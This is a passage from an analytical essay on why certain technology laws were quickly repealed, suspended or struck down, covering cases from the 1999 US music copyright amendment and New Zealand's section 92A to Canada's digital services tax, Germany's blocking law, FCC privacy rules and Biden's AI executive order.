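The repeal left it unsettled, as it had been before the 1999 change, whether sound recordings could be works made for hire. Jeweler (2001), in *The "Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000"*, notes that although adding recordings to the list was meant to make them eligible, removing them did not make them ineligible. A record company could still argue that a track is a contribution to a collective work, and an artist could still dispute that.

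Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, explained in the Congressional Record (2000) that he did not want to choose because some albums are close to a novel, with one person responsible for nearly everything, while others are closer to a film made by a large crew. He hoped the repeal would start a conversation about a broader settlement. No such settlement followed, and the list still has nine kinds of work. Hamilton (2000), a law professor who had testified in May, took a firmer position than either chamber in *The Constitution and Your CDs*, arguing that Congress could not constitutionally extend work-for-hire status to recordings in the first place.

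The first assignments from 1978 reached their 35th year in 2013, and the courts have since dealt with the question piecemeal. In *Waite v. UMG Recordings*, musicians sued Universal Music after it rejected their notices. In 2023 Judge Lewis Kaplan, in New York, refused to let them sue on behalf of a class of artists, because whether a recording is a work made for hire depends on the circumstances in which it was made. That fits Hatch's description of recordings, but it means each artist must argue the point separately. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

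### Does quiet passage make a law fragile?

The amendment may have been repealed quickly because the way it passed left it weak. The people it hurt had not been heard, so they brought a new complaint to Congress afterward. They were easy to identify, and they organized. The benefit went to a few companies, and nobody yet relied on the new rule. If these conditions were enough to cause a quick repeal, other provisions slipped into large bills should be about as vulnerable.

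Nobody heard the artists, but skipped hearings are too common to explain a rare event like this repeal by themselves. Another clause in the same 1999 package received almost no scrutiny and is still law. Celebrities had complained to Berman that strangers were registering their names as web addresses, and he helped add protection for personal names to the cybersquatting bill on the House floor. He told the House Judiciary Committee's copyright subcommittee that he would be amazed if five members had known what was happening. Representative Robert Wexler, a Democrat, added that hardly a week went by without something passing with less than a full hearing.

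Objections to the procedure made the repeal easier to support. Lofgren wanted the old text back, though she had not decided whether recordings should be works made for hire. Members reluctant to side with Sheryl Crow against the record companies could vote for repeal on procedural grounds alone. Attempts to attach a ban on state AI laws to must-pass bills have been far more public than the 1999 change, so opponents could fight them before a vote.

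The artists were less organized at the start than the argument implies. The unions already existed when the amendment passed, and they spotted it, but the artists' coalition did not exist yet. The artists were famous from the beginning, though, which kept the story in the press. Organized groups also often fail to reverse laws that hurt them. In 2006 Congress attached a ban on processing payments for illegal online gambling to a port security bill shortly before a recess. Poker players formed a large association and lobbied for years to undo the ban, and Representative Barney Frank introduced a bill in 2007 to replace it with licensing. The ban is still in force. The comparison isn't perfect, because the House had passed a similar gambling bill that summer, which gave opponents some warning.

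Ragusa's account of why repeals fail implies that the amendment should have been harder to undo because its gains went to a few companies. The RIAA had money and lobbyists, but it had said from the start that the amendment merely clarified existing law, so it could hardly claim that repeal would take something away. Instead, it asked for and got wording that preserved the arguments it had before the amendment. Repeal was an easy concession for the companies because they had publicly denied gaining anything, though nobody on the industry side described it that way.

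The record best supports the claim that nobody yet depended on the new rule. Companies had signed contracts under it for eleven months, but none had used it to keep a recording past its 35th year, and none could have done so for decades. This explains why repeal was easy, but not why it happened. The long delay could equally have been a reason to do nothing. Berman told the hearing that Congress had time because no artist could end a transfer before 2013.

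Passing a law quietly may even protect it in most cases. If laws last because attention fades, as Freitas-Groff suggested, a clause that nobody noticed starts with that advantage. The 1999 amendment lost it within days, when the unions read the conference report, and publicity then led to its repeal.

The repeal also depended on an earlier rule that both sides could accept. Because the old list was ambiguous, Congress could go back to it without deciding against either the artists or the companies. Where the earlier rule clearly favors one side, the other has much more reason to fight a repeal.

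## Laws withdrawn after protest, lobbying or foreign pressure

Repealing the 1999 music copyright change cost no public money and restored a rule that both sides could accept. New Zealand, Maryland, Massachusetts and Canada each withdrew a technology law in harder circumstances. New Zealand still wanted to stop illegal file-sharing after it dropped its chosen method, and the other three gave up tax revenue. Massachusetts withdrew its law 58 days after it took effect, and the others withdrew theirs before the main duty or payment fell due.

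### New Zealand's disconnection rule

In 2008 New Zealand's Parliament updated its copyright law for the internet. Section 92A required every internet service provider to have a policy for closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances", so a household that kept sharing music or films illegally could lose its connection. According to the NZ Herald, the rule also covered businesses that supplied internet access to their own staff.

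Carter points out in *Copyright conundrums* that Parliament gave no guidance on who would judge whether a customer had infringed or what kind of infringement would count.

In the 2007 draft, the clause required a disconnection policy only from providers that wanted protection from liability for their customers' copying. A parliamentary committee recommended deleting it because providers' contracts already let them cut off customers who broke the law, and another section would make them remove infringing material once they knew about it. On April 1, 2008, after the committee had finished its work, the government put the clause back through an amendment. Sutton (2015) notes in *Public Law Ramifications of the Copyright (Infringing File Sharing) Amendment Act 2011* that the public therefore had no chance to comment. The new text required a policy from every provider, including those that did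 not want the protection.

Parliament let the government choose the start date. The Labour government moved it from October 2008 to February 2009 to give providers and copyright owners time to agree on how the section would work. Labour then lost the November election. The providers' industry body thought the section was seriously flawed but drafted a voluntary code of practice, according to the Telecommunications Carriers' Forum's *Annual Report 2008/09* (2009). Under the draft, a mediator would have handled disputes so that providers would not have to judge their own customers.

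In February 2009 opponents organized an online blackout. Facebook and Twitter users replaced their profile pictures with black squares, and website owners replaced their pages with a black screen linking to information about the law (Out-Law News, 2009). The Creative Freedom Foundation, an artists' group, campaigned under the slogan "Guilt Upon Accusation". Its director warned that one virus-infected computer could lead to a whole organization losing its internet access. Carter thinks the foundation was vital because it undercut the claim that all artists wanted tougher copyright law. On February 23 the new prime minister, John Key, postponed the section until March 27 so that the two sides could finish the code.

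The code was never finished. In March 2009 TelstraClear, New Zealand's third-largest telecom company, refused to take part. Its head of corporate services, Matthew Boland, said that customers had reacted on an unprecedented scale and that the company could not disconnect them without proof. He said TelstraClear would obey a clear law but would not sign a code meant to make a bad law work. On March 14 Rodney Hide, a minister and the leader of the ACT party, cited the refusal when he called for repeal in ACT's *Hide To Seek Repeal Of Copyright Law* (2009). Most of the comments on the draft code also criticized the section of the law it was meant to implement.

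On March 23, 2009, four days before section 92A was due to take effect, New Zealand's Cabinet decided not to bring it into force. The commerce minister, Simon Power, cited uncertainty about how it would operate, according to *Government to amend Section 92A* (New Zealand Government, 2009). Prime Minister John Key blamed "fundamental flaws" that had made the code hard to complete, according to *New Zealand withdraws controversial Internet law* (AFP, 2009).

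The blackout was probably only part of the reason for the withdrawal. Sarno, in *New Zealand ditches controversial copyright law*, accepted that the protest had contributed but thought the law was unusually weak to begin with. The blackout won a delay of about a month, and the government withdrew the section only after the industry talks had failed. If the providers had signed a code, Key might well have let the section take effect. But TelstraClear attributed its refusal partly to its customers, so the protest probably also contributed by influencing the company's decision.

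Power published a new proposal in July 2009 and introduced a bill in February 2010, which Parliament passed in April 2011. The 2011 act repealed section 92A, which had never been in force. Since September 2011, a copyright owner has been able to pay a provider to send a customer up to three warnings, initially at NZ$25 a notice. After the third, the owner can take the customer to the Copyright Tribunal, which can order payment of up to NZ$15,000. Sutton found that the awards in the tribunal's 17 decisions from 2013 ranged from about NZ$256 to NZ$914.

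The opponents got a tribunal and fairly small payments instead of disconnection. But the tribunal presumes that a notice is correct unless the customer offers evidence or reasons against it, and the account holder is responsible for anything done on the connection. Parliament also kept a power for courts to suspend accounts for up to six months, which they can use only if the government activates it by regulation.

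### Two state taxes on computer services

In November 2007 Maryland's legislature met in a special session to close a $1.7 billion budget gap. Governor Martin O'Malley had proposed taxing luxury services such as health clubs, but legislators backed down after those businesses protested in the capital. To make up the money, the Senate settled on computer services, according to the Associated Press (2008). The legislature extended the 6% sales tax to programming, system design, data processing and computer repair from July 1, 2008 to mid-2013. It held no public hearings on the idea, and the computer services industry had not yet organized.

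Maryland's computer services industry organized quickly against the state's tax on its services. By early January 2008, the head of the Tech Council of Maryland, a trade group, said the council had met with more than 100 lawmakers, according to The Washington Times (2008). Computer firms formed the Maryland Computer Services Association, which hired Governor Martin O'Malley's former communications director. The state Chamber of Commerce joined in because every business that bought computer services would pay the tax. Early in the 2008 session, 72 of the 141 members of the House had signed on to a repeal bill, according to Government Technology's *Majority of House Members Back Repeal of Maryland's Computer Services Tax*.

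Support from a majority of the House was still not enough to repeal the tax. In late February, as hundreds of computer repairmen and merchants pressed lawmakers at the State House, the chairman of the Senate budget committee told The Washington Times, "We don't have a replacement for $200 million." A Chamber of Commerce official had predicted in January that repeal would depend on finding a better way to balance the budget. By late March the Senate president thought the tax would be repealed, and lawmakers were arguing mainly about whom to charge instead.

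Maryland lawmakers replaced the computer tax partly with a tax on high incomes. The repeal bill created a 6.25% state income tax rate on income above $1 million for three years, moved some sales tax revenue out of the transportation fund and called for $50 million in spending cuts. This gave Governor O'Malley a version of the tax on high earners that the Senate had refused him in November. The Senate passed the bill 30–17 and the House 93–44, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Budget Financing Act*. O'Malley signed it on April 8, 2008, twelve weeks before the computer tax was due to begin.

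Those votes were probably closer than opinion on the computer tax itself, because the bill also raised income tax on people with incomes above $1 million. About 6,300 tax returns a year showed incomes that high, and 41% of them came from Montgomery County, whose delegates objected. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2008) put the revenue lost by repealing the computer tax at $214 million in the first year. After new revenue and cuts, the state would be only $9.5 million worse off that year, but $191 million worse off in fiscal 2013, because the higher income tax rate would have expired. Ragusa argued that repeals fail partly because their sponsors have little to bargain with; Maryland's sponsors did have something to offer, though most of it was temporary.

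Massachusetts made a similar mistake five years later. In the summer of 2013 its legislature overrode Governor Deval Patrick's veto to pass a tax package worth about $500 million, mostly for transportation. The votes were 123–33 in the House and 35–5 in the Senate, according to Ryan's *Massachusetts Repeals Tax on Computer System Design Services* (2013). The package applied the state's 6.25% sales tax to computer system design and to the customizing of ready-made software. Officials expected this to raise $161 million in the first year.

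The tax took effect on July 31. The Bond Buyer's *Massachusetts Tech Tax Kicks Up a Stir, and a Repeal* reported that technology executives had largely missed it until after the bill passed. They then warned loudly that it would stifle innovation and cost jobs. The Massachusetts High Technology Council, a trade group, later said that the tax had made a new generation of companies aware of their role in the state's economy.

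On September 12 the leaders of both chambers announced they would repeal the tax. The House voted 156–1 and the Senate 38–0, so nearly all of the 123 representatives who had overridden Patrick's veto must have changed sides. Patrick signed the repeal on September 27. It was retroactive to July 31, so sellers had to return the tax they had collected. Sellers that had already sent the money to the state had until the end of the year to claim it back, according to JD Supra's *Massachusetts Tax Alert*.

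Massachusetts did not replace the tax. Legislative leaders planned to cover the loss with a budget surplus, according to AIM (2013), a business association, and the Senate president ruled out any other new tax that session. Legislators did not have to vote for a tax on someone else, which helps explain why the vote margins were so much wider than Maryland's.

### Canada's digital services tax

Canada announced a digital services tax in 2020, arguing that large technology companies could earn revenue from Canadians without paying tax on it in Canada. It preferred an international agreement but went ahead while negotiations continued. The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Services Tax Act* (2024) became law on June 20, 2024. It taxed large companies 3% on annual digital services revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million, retroactive to 2022, according to Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital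 services tax to advance stalled trade talks with US* (2025). These companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Uber and Airbnb, and the first payments were due on June 30, 2025.

The Biden administration objected to Canada's digital services tax in 2024 and requested formal consultations under the North American trade agreement, but Canada kept the tax. On June 27, 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and by June 29 he was promising a new tariff on Canadian goods within a week. Canada had exported about $413 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. On the evening of June 29, the Canadian government said it would rescind the tax, and it halted the collection due the next day. The two governments agreed to resume talks and aim for a deal by July 21, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations*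 (2025).

Only Parliament can repeal an act, so the tax stayed on the books for almost nine months after the announcement. The government put the repeal in a budget bill in November 2025, and the Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) became law on March 26, 2026, 21 months after the tax was enacted. The act treats the tax as repealed from its first day as law, and companies that had already paid it get a refund with interest.

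Prime Minister Mark Carney's government ended the trade negotiations without a deal in August 2026, partly over American demands about Canada's rules for making Canadian content easier to find online. In September the leader of the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec party, asked Carney in Parliament whether he would reconsider his decision to drop the digital services tax, since the concession had not worked. "No," Carney replied, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax* (2026). The threat lasted one weekend, but the tax may be gone for good, because restoring it would take a new act and would probably revive the dispute.

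Foreign pressure does not always succeed. Carter reports that New Zealand's negotiators used the campaign against section 92A to resist American pressure for tougher copyright rules during trade talks after 2009. Canada had no similar protest movement to cite in defense of its digital services tax, and it faced a specific tariff threat with a deadline.

### A Maryland tax that survived

Maryland taxed technology services again in 2025, once more after other businesses had complained. Lawmakers first considered a broad tax on services that businesses sell to one another, then narrowed it to technology and data after these objections, according to Venable's *Maryland Enacts 3% Sales Tax on Technology and Data Services* (2025). Governor Wes Moore signed the budget law on May 20, and the 3% tax began on July 1. MACPA's *Maryland's final fiscal 2025 budget* (2025) put the expected revenue at about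 $500 million a year.

Some companies considered moving from Maryland to nearby states, none of which had a tech sales tax like Maryland's. A senior Democratic senator proposed exempting services that businesses use to produce something else, which would have cut the tax's revenue by about 37%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Maryland Seeks Carveouts on Tech Sales Tax to Avoid Job Loss* (2026). In March 2026 the Senate narrowly defeated an attempt to repeal the tax through the budget bill, and the exemption bill stalled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Tech Tax Survives Repeal Efforts at Bill Deadline* (2026). The industry won one concession that May, an exemption for sales between companies in the same corporate group.

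### The gap before a law begins

A law seems most vulnerable to withdrawal between its adoption and its effective date, when people can already see its burdens but nobody yet has benefits to defend. If the law is a tax, the government also does not yet rely on the revenue and would owe few refunds after a repeal.

| Law | Time from adoption to start | Withdrawn | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, section 92A | About 6 months, extended to nearly 12 | 4 days before the start | Notices and a tribunal |
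| Maryland, 2007 tax | 7 months | 12 weeks before the start | Temporary tax on high incomes, fund transfers and cuts |
| Massachusetts, 2013 tax | Under 2 months | 58 days after the start | None; budget surplus |
| Canada, digital services tax | 1 year to first payment | 1 day before first payment | None |
| Maryland, 2025 tax | 6 weeks | Not withdrawn | – |

Maryland's computer firms used the gap to form an association and find allies. In the New Zealand and Canadian cases, governments changed during the gap. New Zealand elected one that had no reason to defend its predecessor's clause, and the United States got a president who was willing to break off talks with Canada. Before Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect, the state's legislature delayed it and then replaced it.

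A law can be repealed without a gap between its passage and its enforcement, and such a gap doesn't guarantee repeal. Massachusetts repealed its software services tax when companies were already collecting it. Canada kept its digital services tax through most of a year of American objections and dropped it only after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

The legislative calendar may matter more than the length of the gap. Maryland's 2007 tax passed in November, and the regular session opened in January, so lawmakers could repeal it before it raised any revenue. Massachusetts lawmakers could also vote within weeks. In 2025 Maryland's regular session ended in April, before the governor signed the tax, and lawmakers next fought over it in the 2026 session. By the March votes, the tax had been in force for more than eight months, and the state was counting on the revenue.

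The two Maryland taxes differ in other ways that could explain the result just as well. The 2025 rate was half the earlier one, and the 2025 tax's $500 million in revenue would be much harder to replace than the earlier tax's $200 million. Businesses also gave their views before the 2025 vote and won a narrower tax. The 2025 tax could still be repealed within three years of its adoption, a period that ends in May 2028.

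Who bears the burden of a law also matters, though New Zealand's case doesn't fit the usual pattern. The state taxes and Canada's tax fell on identifiable companies, while the benefits were spread across a whole budget. New Zealand's Section 92A was closer to the reverse. It would have benefited organized film and record companies and burdened any household or business with an internet account. Such a scattered group usually loses these fights, but people could easily picture losing their connection, and the internet made it easier for them to organize. The government also needed internet providers to carry out the rule, and a few companies could refuse together in a way that a million customers could not.

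## Rules undone by a new government

New Zealand's incoming government was not committed to section 92A, but it dropped the section only after talks between internet providers and copyright owners had failed. In Germany in 2009 and in the United States in 2017 and 2025, a party that had opposed a rule from the start took office and set about removing it. How long that took depended largely on the rule's legal form. President Trump revoked an executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in 2025, and Congress canceled a set of agency rules on internet privacy ten weeks into his first term in 2017. Germany's new coalition took just over two years to repeal a statute on blocking websites, although it had stopped the law from working within four months.

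### Germany's blocking law

Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's family minister, began pressing internet providers in 2008 to block websites that showed the sexual abuse of children. Some providers signed agreements with the police, but the government decided that blocking needed a law. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed one on June 18, 2009, by 389 votes to 146.

The Federal Criminal Police Office was to send providers a secret list of sites every day, and a user who tried to open one would see a red stop sign. The duty to block applied to providers with at least 10,000 customers, according to *Judicial and Legislative Developments on Internet Child Pornography* (Bron, 2010).

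Opponents of the law, none of whom defended the websites, argued that users could easily get around the blocks and that the state would soon extend the list to other material. More than 130,000 people signed a petition against the law (Ermert, 2009, *Germany Builds Infrastructure To Block The Internet*). Martina Krogmann, who had negotiated the final text for Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, conceded that the fear of extension was "not unfounded", since a Hamburg court had already discussed using blocks against other illegal content. Max Stadler of the Free Democrats, a small liberal party then in opposition, called an extension "as sure as death and taxes".

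Merkel stayed in office after the election that September, but the Free Democrats, who had voted against the law, replaced the Social Democrats, who had voted for it, as her coalition partner. The new coalition agreed not to block any sites.

At that point the law was not yet in force because President Horst Köhler had not signed it. He asked the government for more information in November and signed on February 17, 2010, after finding no serious conflict with the constitution, according to EDRi's *Germany's President signs an Internet bill against his own government* (2010). The law took effect six days later, although the government had already decided not to use it.

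### On the books and without effect

A German government cannot repeal a statute by itself, so this one relied on how it interpreted one of the law's conditions. The law allowed the police to list a site only if efforts to have it deleted were unlikely to succeed within a reasonable time. On the day Köhler signed it, the interior ministry sent the police a letter, *Umsetzung des Zugangserschwerungsgesetzes* (Bundesinnenministerium, 2010), instructing them to treat a request to the country hosting the site as likely to succeed. Since the police could always send such a request, no site would qualify for the list.

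The letter also told the police to send no lists to providers, to end the earlier contracts with five large providers, and not to finish the technical guideline that providers would have followed. Providers still had a legal duty to block whatever was on the list, but they received no list, so they complied without blocking anything. The letter went further than the Colorado attorney general's promise not to enforce that state's AI Act, because a company that ignored the Colorado act would still have been breaking it.

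It is doubtful whether a ministry may suspend a law by instruction. At a hearing in November 2010, Jürgen-Peter Graf, a judge at Germany's highest criminal court, said this could not be right (Bundestag, *Protokoll der 29. Sitzung*, 2011). He nevertheless opposed repeal and wanted the police to start blocking sites, because 44% of those they had reported were still online a week later. Dieter Frey, a lawyer on the same panel, thought the law itself unconstitutional, partly because it let internet providers choose how to block sites. One earlier block by IP address had cut off 3.5 million lawful pages along with its target.

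The hearing concerned three opposition bills to repeal the law. One came from the Social Democrats, who had helped pass it 17 months earlier.

The coalition agreed on repeal in April 2011. *German Internet blocking law to be withdrawn* (Lisken, 2011) reported speculation that the Free Democrats had made a deal linking repeal to a new law on storing telephone and internet records, which they denied. The official reason for repeal was that deleting child pornography worked. From October 2010 the police had reported foreign sites to hotlines in the host country as well as through Interpol. More than 90% of the reported material was usually gone by the second week, and about 98% after four weeks, according to the repeal bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Aufhebung von Sperrregelungen bei der Bekämpfung von Kinderpornographie* (Bundesregierung, 2011).

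Those figures made repeal easy to defend, but they can't explain why the government never applied the law, because it had decided not to in the autumn of 2009, before anyone had collected them. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Koalition will Internet-Sperrgesetz abschaffen* (2011), a statement by the Social Democrats in parliament, credited the online protests, the petition and a pending constitutional complaint. The protests probably had their main effect through the Free Democrats, who had taken up the same objections before the election and could then insist on them.

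The Bundestag voted for repeal on December 1, 2011. By then the law had been in force for 21 months, and the police had sent no lists. Under the convention that a dormant law has not yet been reversed, the December vote counts as the reversal. The Bundestag also asked the government to report each year on how well deletion was working, according to Deutsche Welle's *Erase not block* (2011).

### Canceling a rule by simple majority

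Until 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, policed the privacy practices of internet providers. That year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. This put the providers outside the FTC's authority, so the FCC wrote its own privacy rules. It adopted them in October 2016 in a 3–2 party-line vote, less than two weeks before the presidential election.

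The rules required a provider to get a customer's consent before using sensitive data for marketing, and counted web browsing and app use as sensitive. Google and Facebook could use the same kind of data without asking first, which was the providers' main complaint, according to Next TV's *Congress Powers Down FCC's Privacy Rules*. Digital advertisers, app developers and the Consumer Technology Association also opposed the rules, according to Cooley's *Congress Has Repealed the FCC's Privacy Rules* (2017).

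After Trump took office, the FCC, under its new Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, soon voted 2–1 to suspend the rules' data security requirements. Rescinding all the rules would have required a full rulemaking, and a later Democratic majority could have used the same process to restore them. Republicans in Congress instead used the Congressional Review Act to repeal the rules.

Under that act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Any member may then introduce a resolution against the rule, according to Pérez (2019). The statute fixes the resolution's wording and bars amendments, so members must accept or reject the whole rule. If a Senate committee has not acted on the resolution after 20 days, 30 senators can bring it to the floor. Debate there is limited to ten hours, which prevents a filibuster,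 so a simple majority can pass the resolution. Few presidents would sign a resolution against a rule written by their own appointees, so the procedure is useful mainly just after the White House changes parties.

The Senate passed the resolution 50–48 on March 23, 2017, and the House followed 215–205 on March 28, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Trump signed it on April 3. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 115-22* (2017) is a single sentence that identifies the rule and declares that it "shall have no force or effect".

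An ordinary repeal bill with 50 supporters would have failed in the Senate, but this procedure let the sponsors succeed without votes from the other party. Ragusa's point that sponsors of a repeal have little to bargain with applies even more strongly here, because they could not change the wording. Few of the rules had taken effect, according to Kelley Drye's *Congress Repeals FCC 2016 Privacy Order via Congressional Review Act*, so companies also had little to undo.

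### The bar on a similar rule

When Congress cancels a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the reversal lasts because the agency cannot reissue the rule without a new statute. If an agency rescinds its own rule, later administrations can write it again. Fifty senators are enough to cancel a rule, but the statute needed to restore it usually takes sixty.

The act does not define "substantially the same", and courts have seldom had to decide what it means. The broadband rules have now led to a test of the phrase. In December 2023 the FCC, under a Democratic majority, adopted rules requiring telephone companies to report data breaches. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the 2016 package had contained similar requirements, which covered a similarly broad range of personal information and rested on the same legal authority. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who now chairs the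 agency, dissented, arguing that Congress had already forbidden such a rule.

In August 2025 a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the breach rules, as Mayer Brown's *Sixth Circuit Allows Congressional Review Act Challenge* (2025) reported. The majority compared them with the whole 2016 package, which had covered much more, while the industry wanted them compared only with the matching part. If the panel was right, an agency could bring back much of a canceled package in pieces. Under the industry's reading, canceling a package would bar the agency from reissuing any part of it, so agencies would have to be wary of including a modest rule in an ambitious package.

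The full court took up the case again, which set aside the panel's ruling. Its judges asked both sides hard questions in October 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*). The court's answer also matters for California's vehicle emissions standards, against which the Trump administration has used the same act (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*).

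The bar applies to federal agencies but not to states. Within days of the vote in Congress, Minnesota's legislature voted to stop internet providers from collecting customers' personal information without written consent, according to Perkins Coie (2017). Maine enacted a consent law for providers in 2019.

### The 2023 executive order on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on October 30, 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, from writing guidance on testing AI models to setting rules for their own use of AI.

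The main reporting requirement in Biden's executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its safety test results and how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order.

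In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned this duty into quarterly reporting. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office, so the duty still depended on the order. To remove a final rule, the new administration would have had to go through rulemaking again or ask Congress to cancel it, and cancellation by Congress would also have barred later administrations from adopting a similar rule.

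The Republican Party's platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, a little under 15 months after Biden signed it, in a document that also canceled dozens of other Biden actions.

Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Three days later Trump signed another order telling officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. A good deal survived the review, some of it in altered form:

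- **Guidance for agencies.** The White House budget office had told agencies in March 2024 how to manage their own use of AI. It issued a looser version in April 2025, which kept chief AI officers, public inventories of AI uses and minimum safeguards for high-impact ones.
- **The federal AI institute.** The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute, inside its standards agency, days after the 2023 order. In June 2025 it renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on voluntary standards and national security risks.
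- **Testing agreements.** OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models before release. Both companies described continuing joint work with the renamed center in September 2025.
- **Company promises.** Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. These were older than the order, so its revocation did not touch them, but no agency could enforce them either.

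The reporting duty in Biden's executive order ended when Trump revoked the order. California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and a president cannot revoke a state law. A later president could revoke Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws as easily as Trump did Biden's.

### What outlasted the text

| Rule | Adoption to removal | New government to removal | Votes needed | What remained |
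|---|---|---|---|---|
| German blocking law | 29 months | 25 months | Majority of the Bundestag (none to stop applying it) | Deletion work by police and hotlines; yearly reports |
| US broadband privacy rules | 5 months | 10 weeks | Simple majority in both chambers, plus the president | Older telephone privacy rules; a ban on similar rules |
| US executive order on AI | Nearly 15 months | Same day | None | Agency guidance, the renamed institute, voluntary agreements |

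How many months a rule survived depends heavily on when in its term the old government adopted it, so the time from the change of government is a better measure of how easy the rule was to undo. That time grows with the number of votes required. The German law took longer to repeal than its legal form demanded. The coalition had a majority in parliament, and all three opposition parties had bills for repeal. But half the government had voted for the law only months before, and once the ministry had stopped applying it, there was little hurry to repeal it.

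Ragusa found that new majorities in Congress often try to repeal old laws they have long resented. Among orders and agency rules, however, the newest are the easiest to undo, since the Congressional Review Act covers only rules from the previous few months.

One explanation is that a rule's effects survive its repeal if it has created an institution or gained organized supporters who would notice its loss and fight it. The AI order fits this explanation best. The institute had staff, technical work under way and support from industry. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had urged Congress to establish it in law. The reporting duty had no such supporters, and nobody outside the government depended on the reports.

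But the institute's most useful supporters were the companies whose models it tested, and they were defending a voluntary arrangement that they could leave. This suggests, more narrowly, that the parts of an order most likely to survive are those the regulated companies are content to keep. The guidance for agencies needs a different explanation, because Congress had already required the budget office to issue such guidance in laws of 2020 and 2022, whether or not anyone supported the memo.

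In Germany, the institution that lasted was an agreement between the police and the hotlines, signed in November 2007, before the law passed. The police expanded it while the blocking rules went unused, and the government publicly cited this network as its reason for repeal. The blocking list was never created, so it had no staff or users who might have defended it.

The privacy rules are the hardest case for the claim because they fell in five months despite support from an established agency and organized privacy groups. The agency did not protect them because the new president's party now ran it. Customers had barely begun to benefit, so few would have noticed a loss. The older privacy rules for telephone companies, which the companies had been following for years, survived. The FCC formally reinstated them in June 2017, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Takes Pains So That Code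 Of Federal Regulations Contains Current FCC*.

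## Laws blocked or struck down by courts

Germany's blocking law and the American broadband rules were reversed after elections changed who was in power. But a court can stop a law while the government that passed it is still in office and defending it, and a single plaintiff can start the case. Courts can also act within weeks. A federal judge blocked one California law 15 days after the governor signed it, and France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for children 24 days after Parliament adopted it.

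### How a court stops a law

To challenge a law in US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the law causes and that a ruling could fix. A credible threat of enforcement is enough, so a company can sue before the law takes effect and without first breaking it. A trade association can often sue on its members' behalf. The defendant is usually the official who would enforce the law, which is why California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the named defendant in so many of these cases.

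A full case can take years, so plaintiffs usually ask for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the law in the meantime. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. NRDC*, they must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. In speech cases, plaintiffs who are likely to win tend to meet the other requirements too, because the Supreme Court treats even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm.

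In 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in late July, about three months after the law passed, and asked for an emergency order three days before it took effect. The judge denied that order and, in September, a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Mike Masnick, who dislikes both Musk and the apps, argued in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the ban was flawed because it was not narrowly tailored. If he is right, xAI's delay may have saved a legally vulnerable law.

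The outcome also depends on how skeptically the judge examines the law. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the judge applies strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. The most lenient test, from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, applies to rules that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Those rules must be reasonably connected to the government's purpose and not unduly burdensome.

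In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts can protect the people who sue over a policy but probably lack the power to bar the government from enforcing it against everyone. A law can therefore be unenforceable against one company and still in force against its competitors.

### The Communications Decency Act

President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act on February 8, 1996, as part of a larger telecommunications law. One provision made it a crime to knowingly send an "indecent" message to someone under 18. Another made it a crime to send or display "patently offensive" material about sexual or excretory activities where minors could see it. Each crime carried up to two years in prison.

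The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on behalf of fifty groups, according to Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. Congress had provided a fast track for such challenges, with a three-judge panel followed by a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The panel blocked the provisions in June 1996, and the Supreme Court struck them down in June 1997, a little over 16 months after Clinton signed them.

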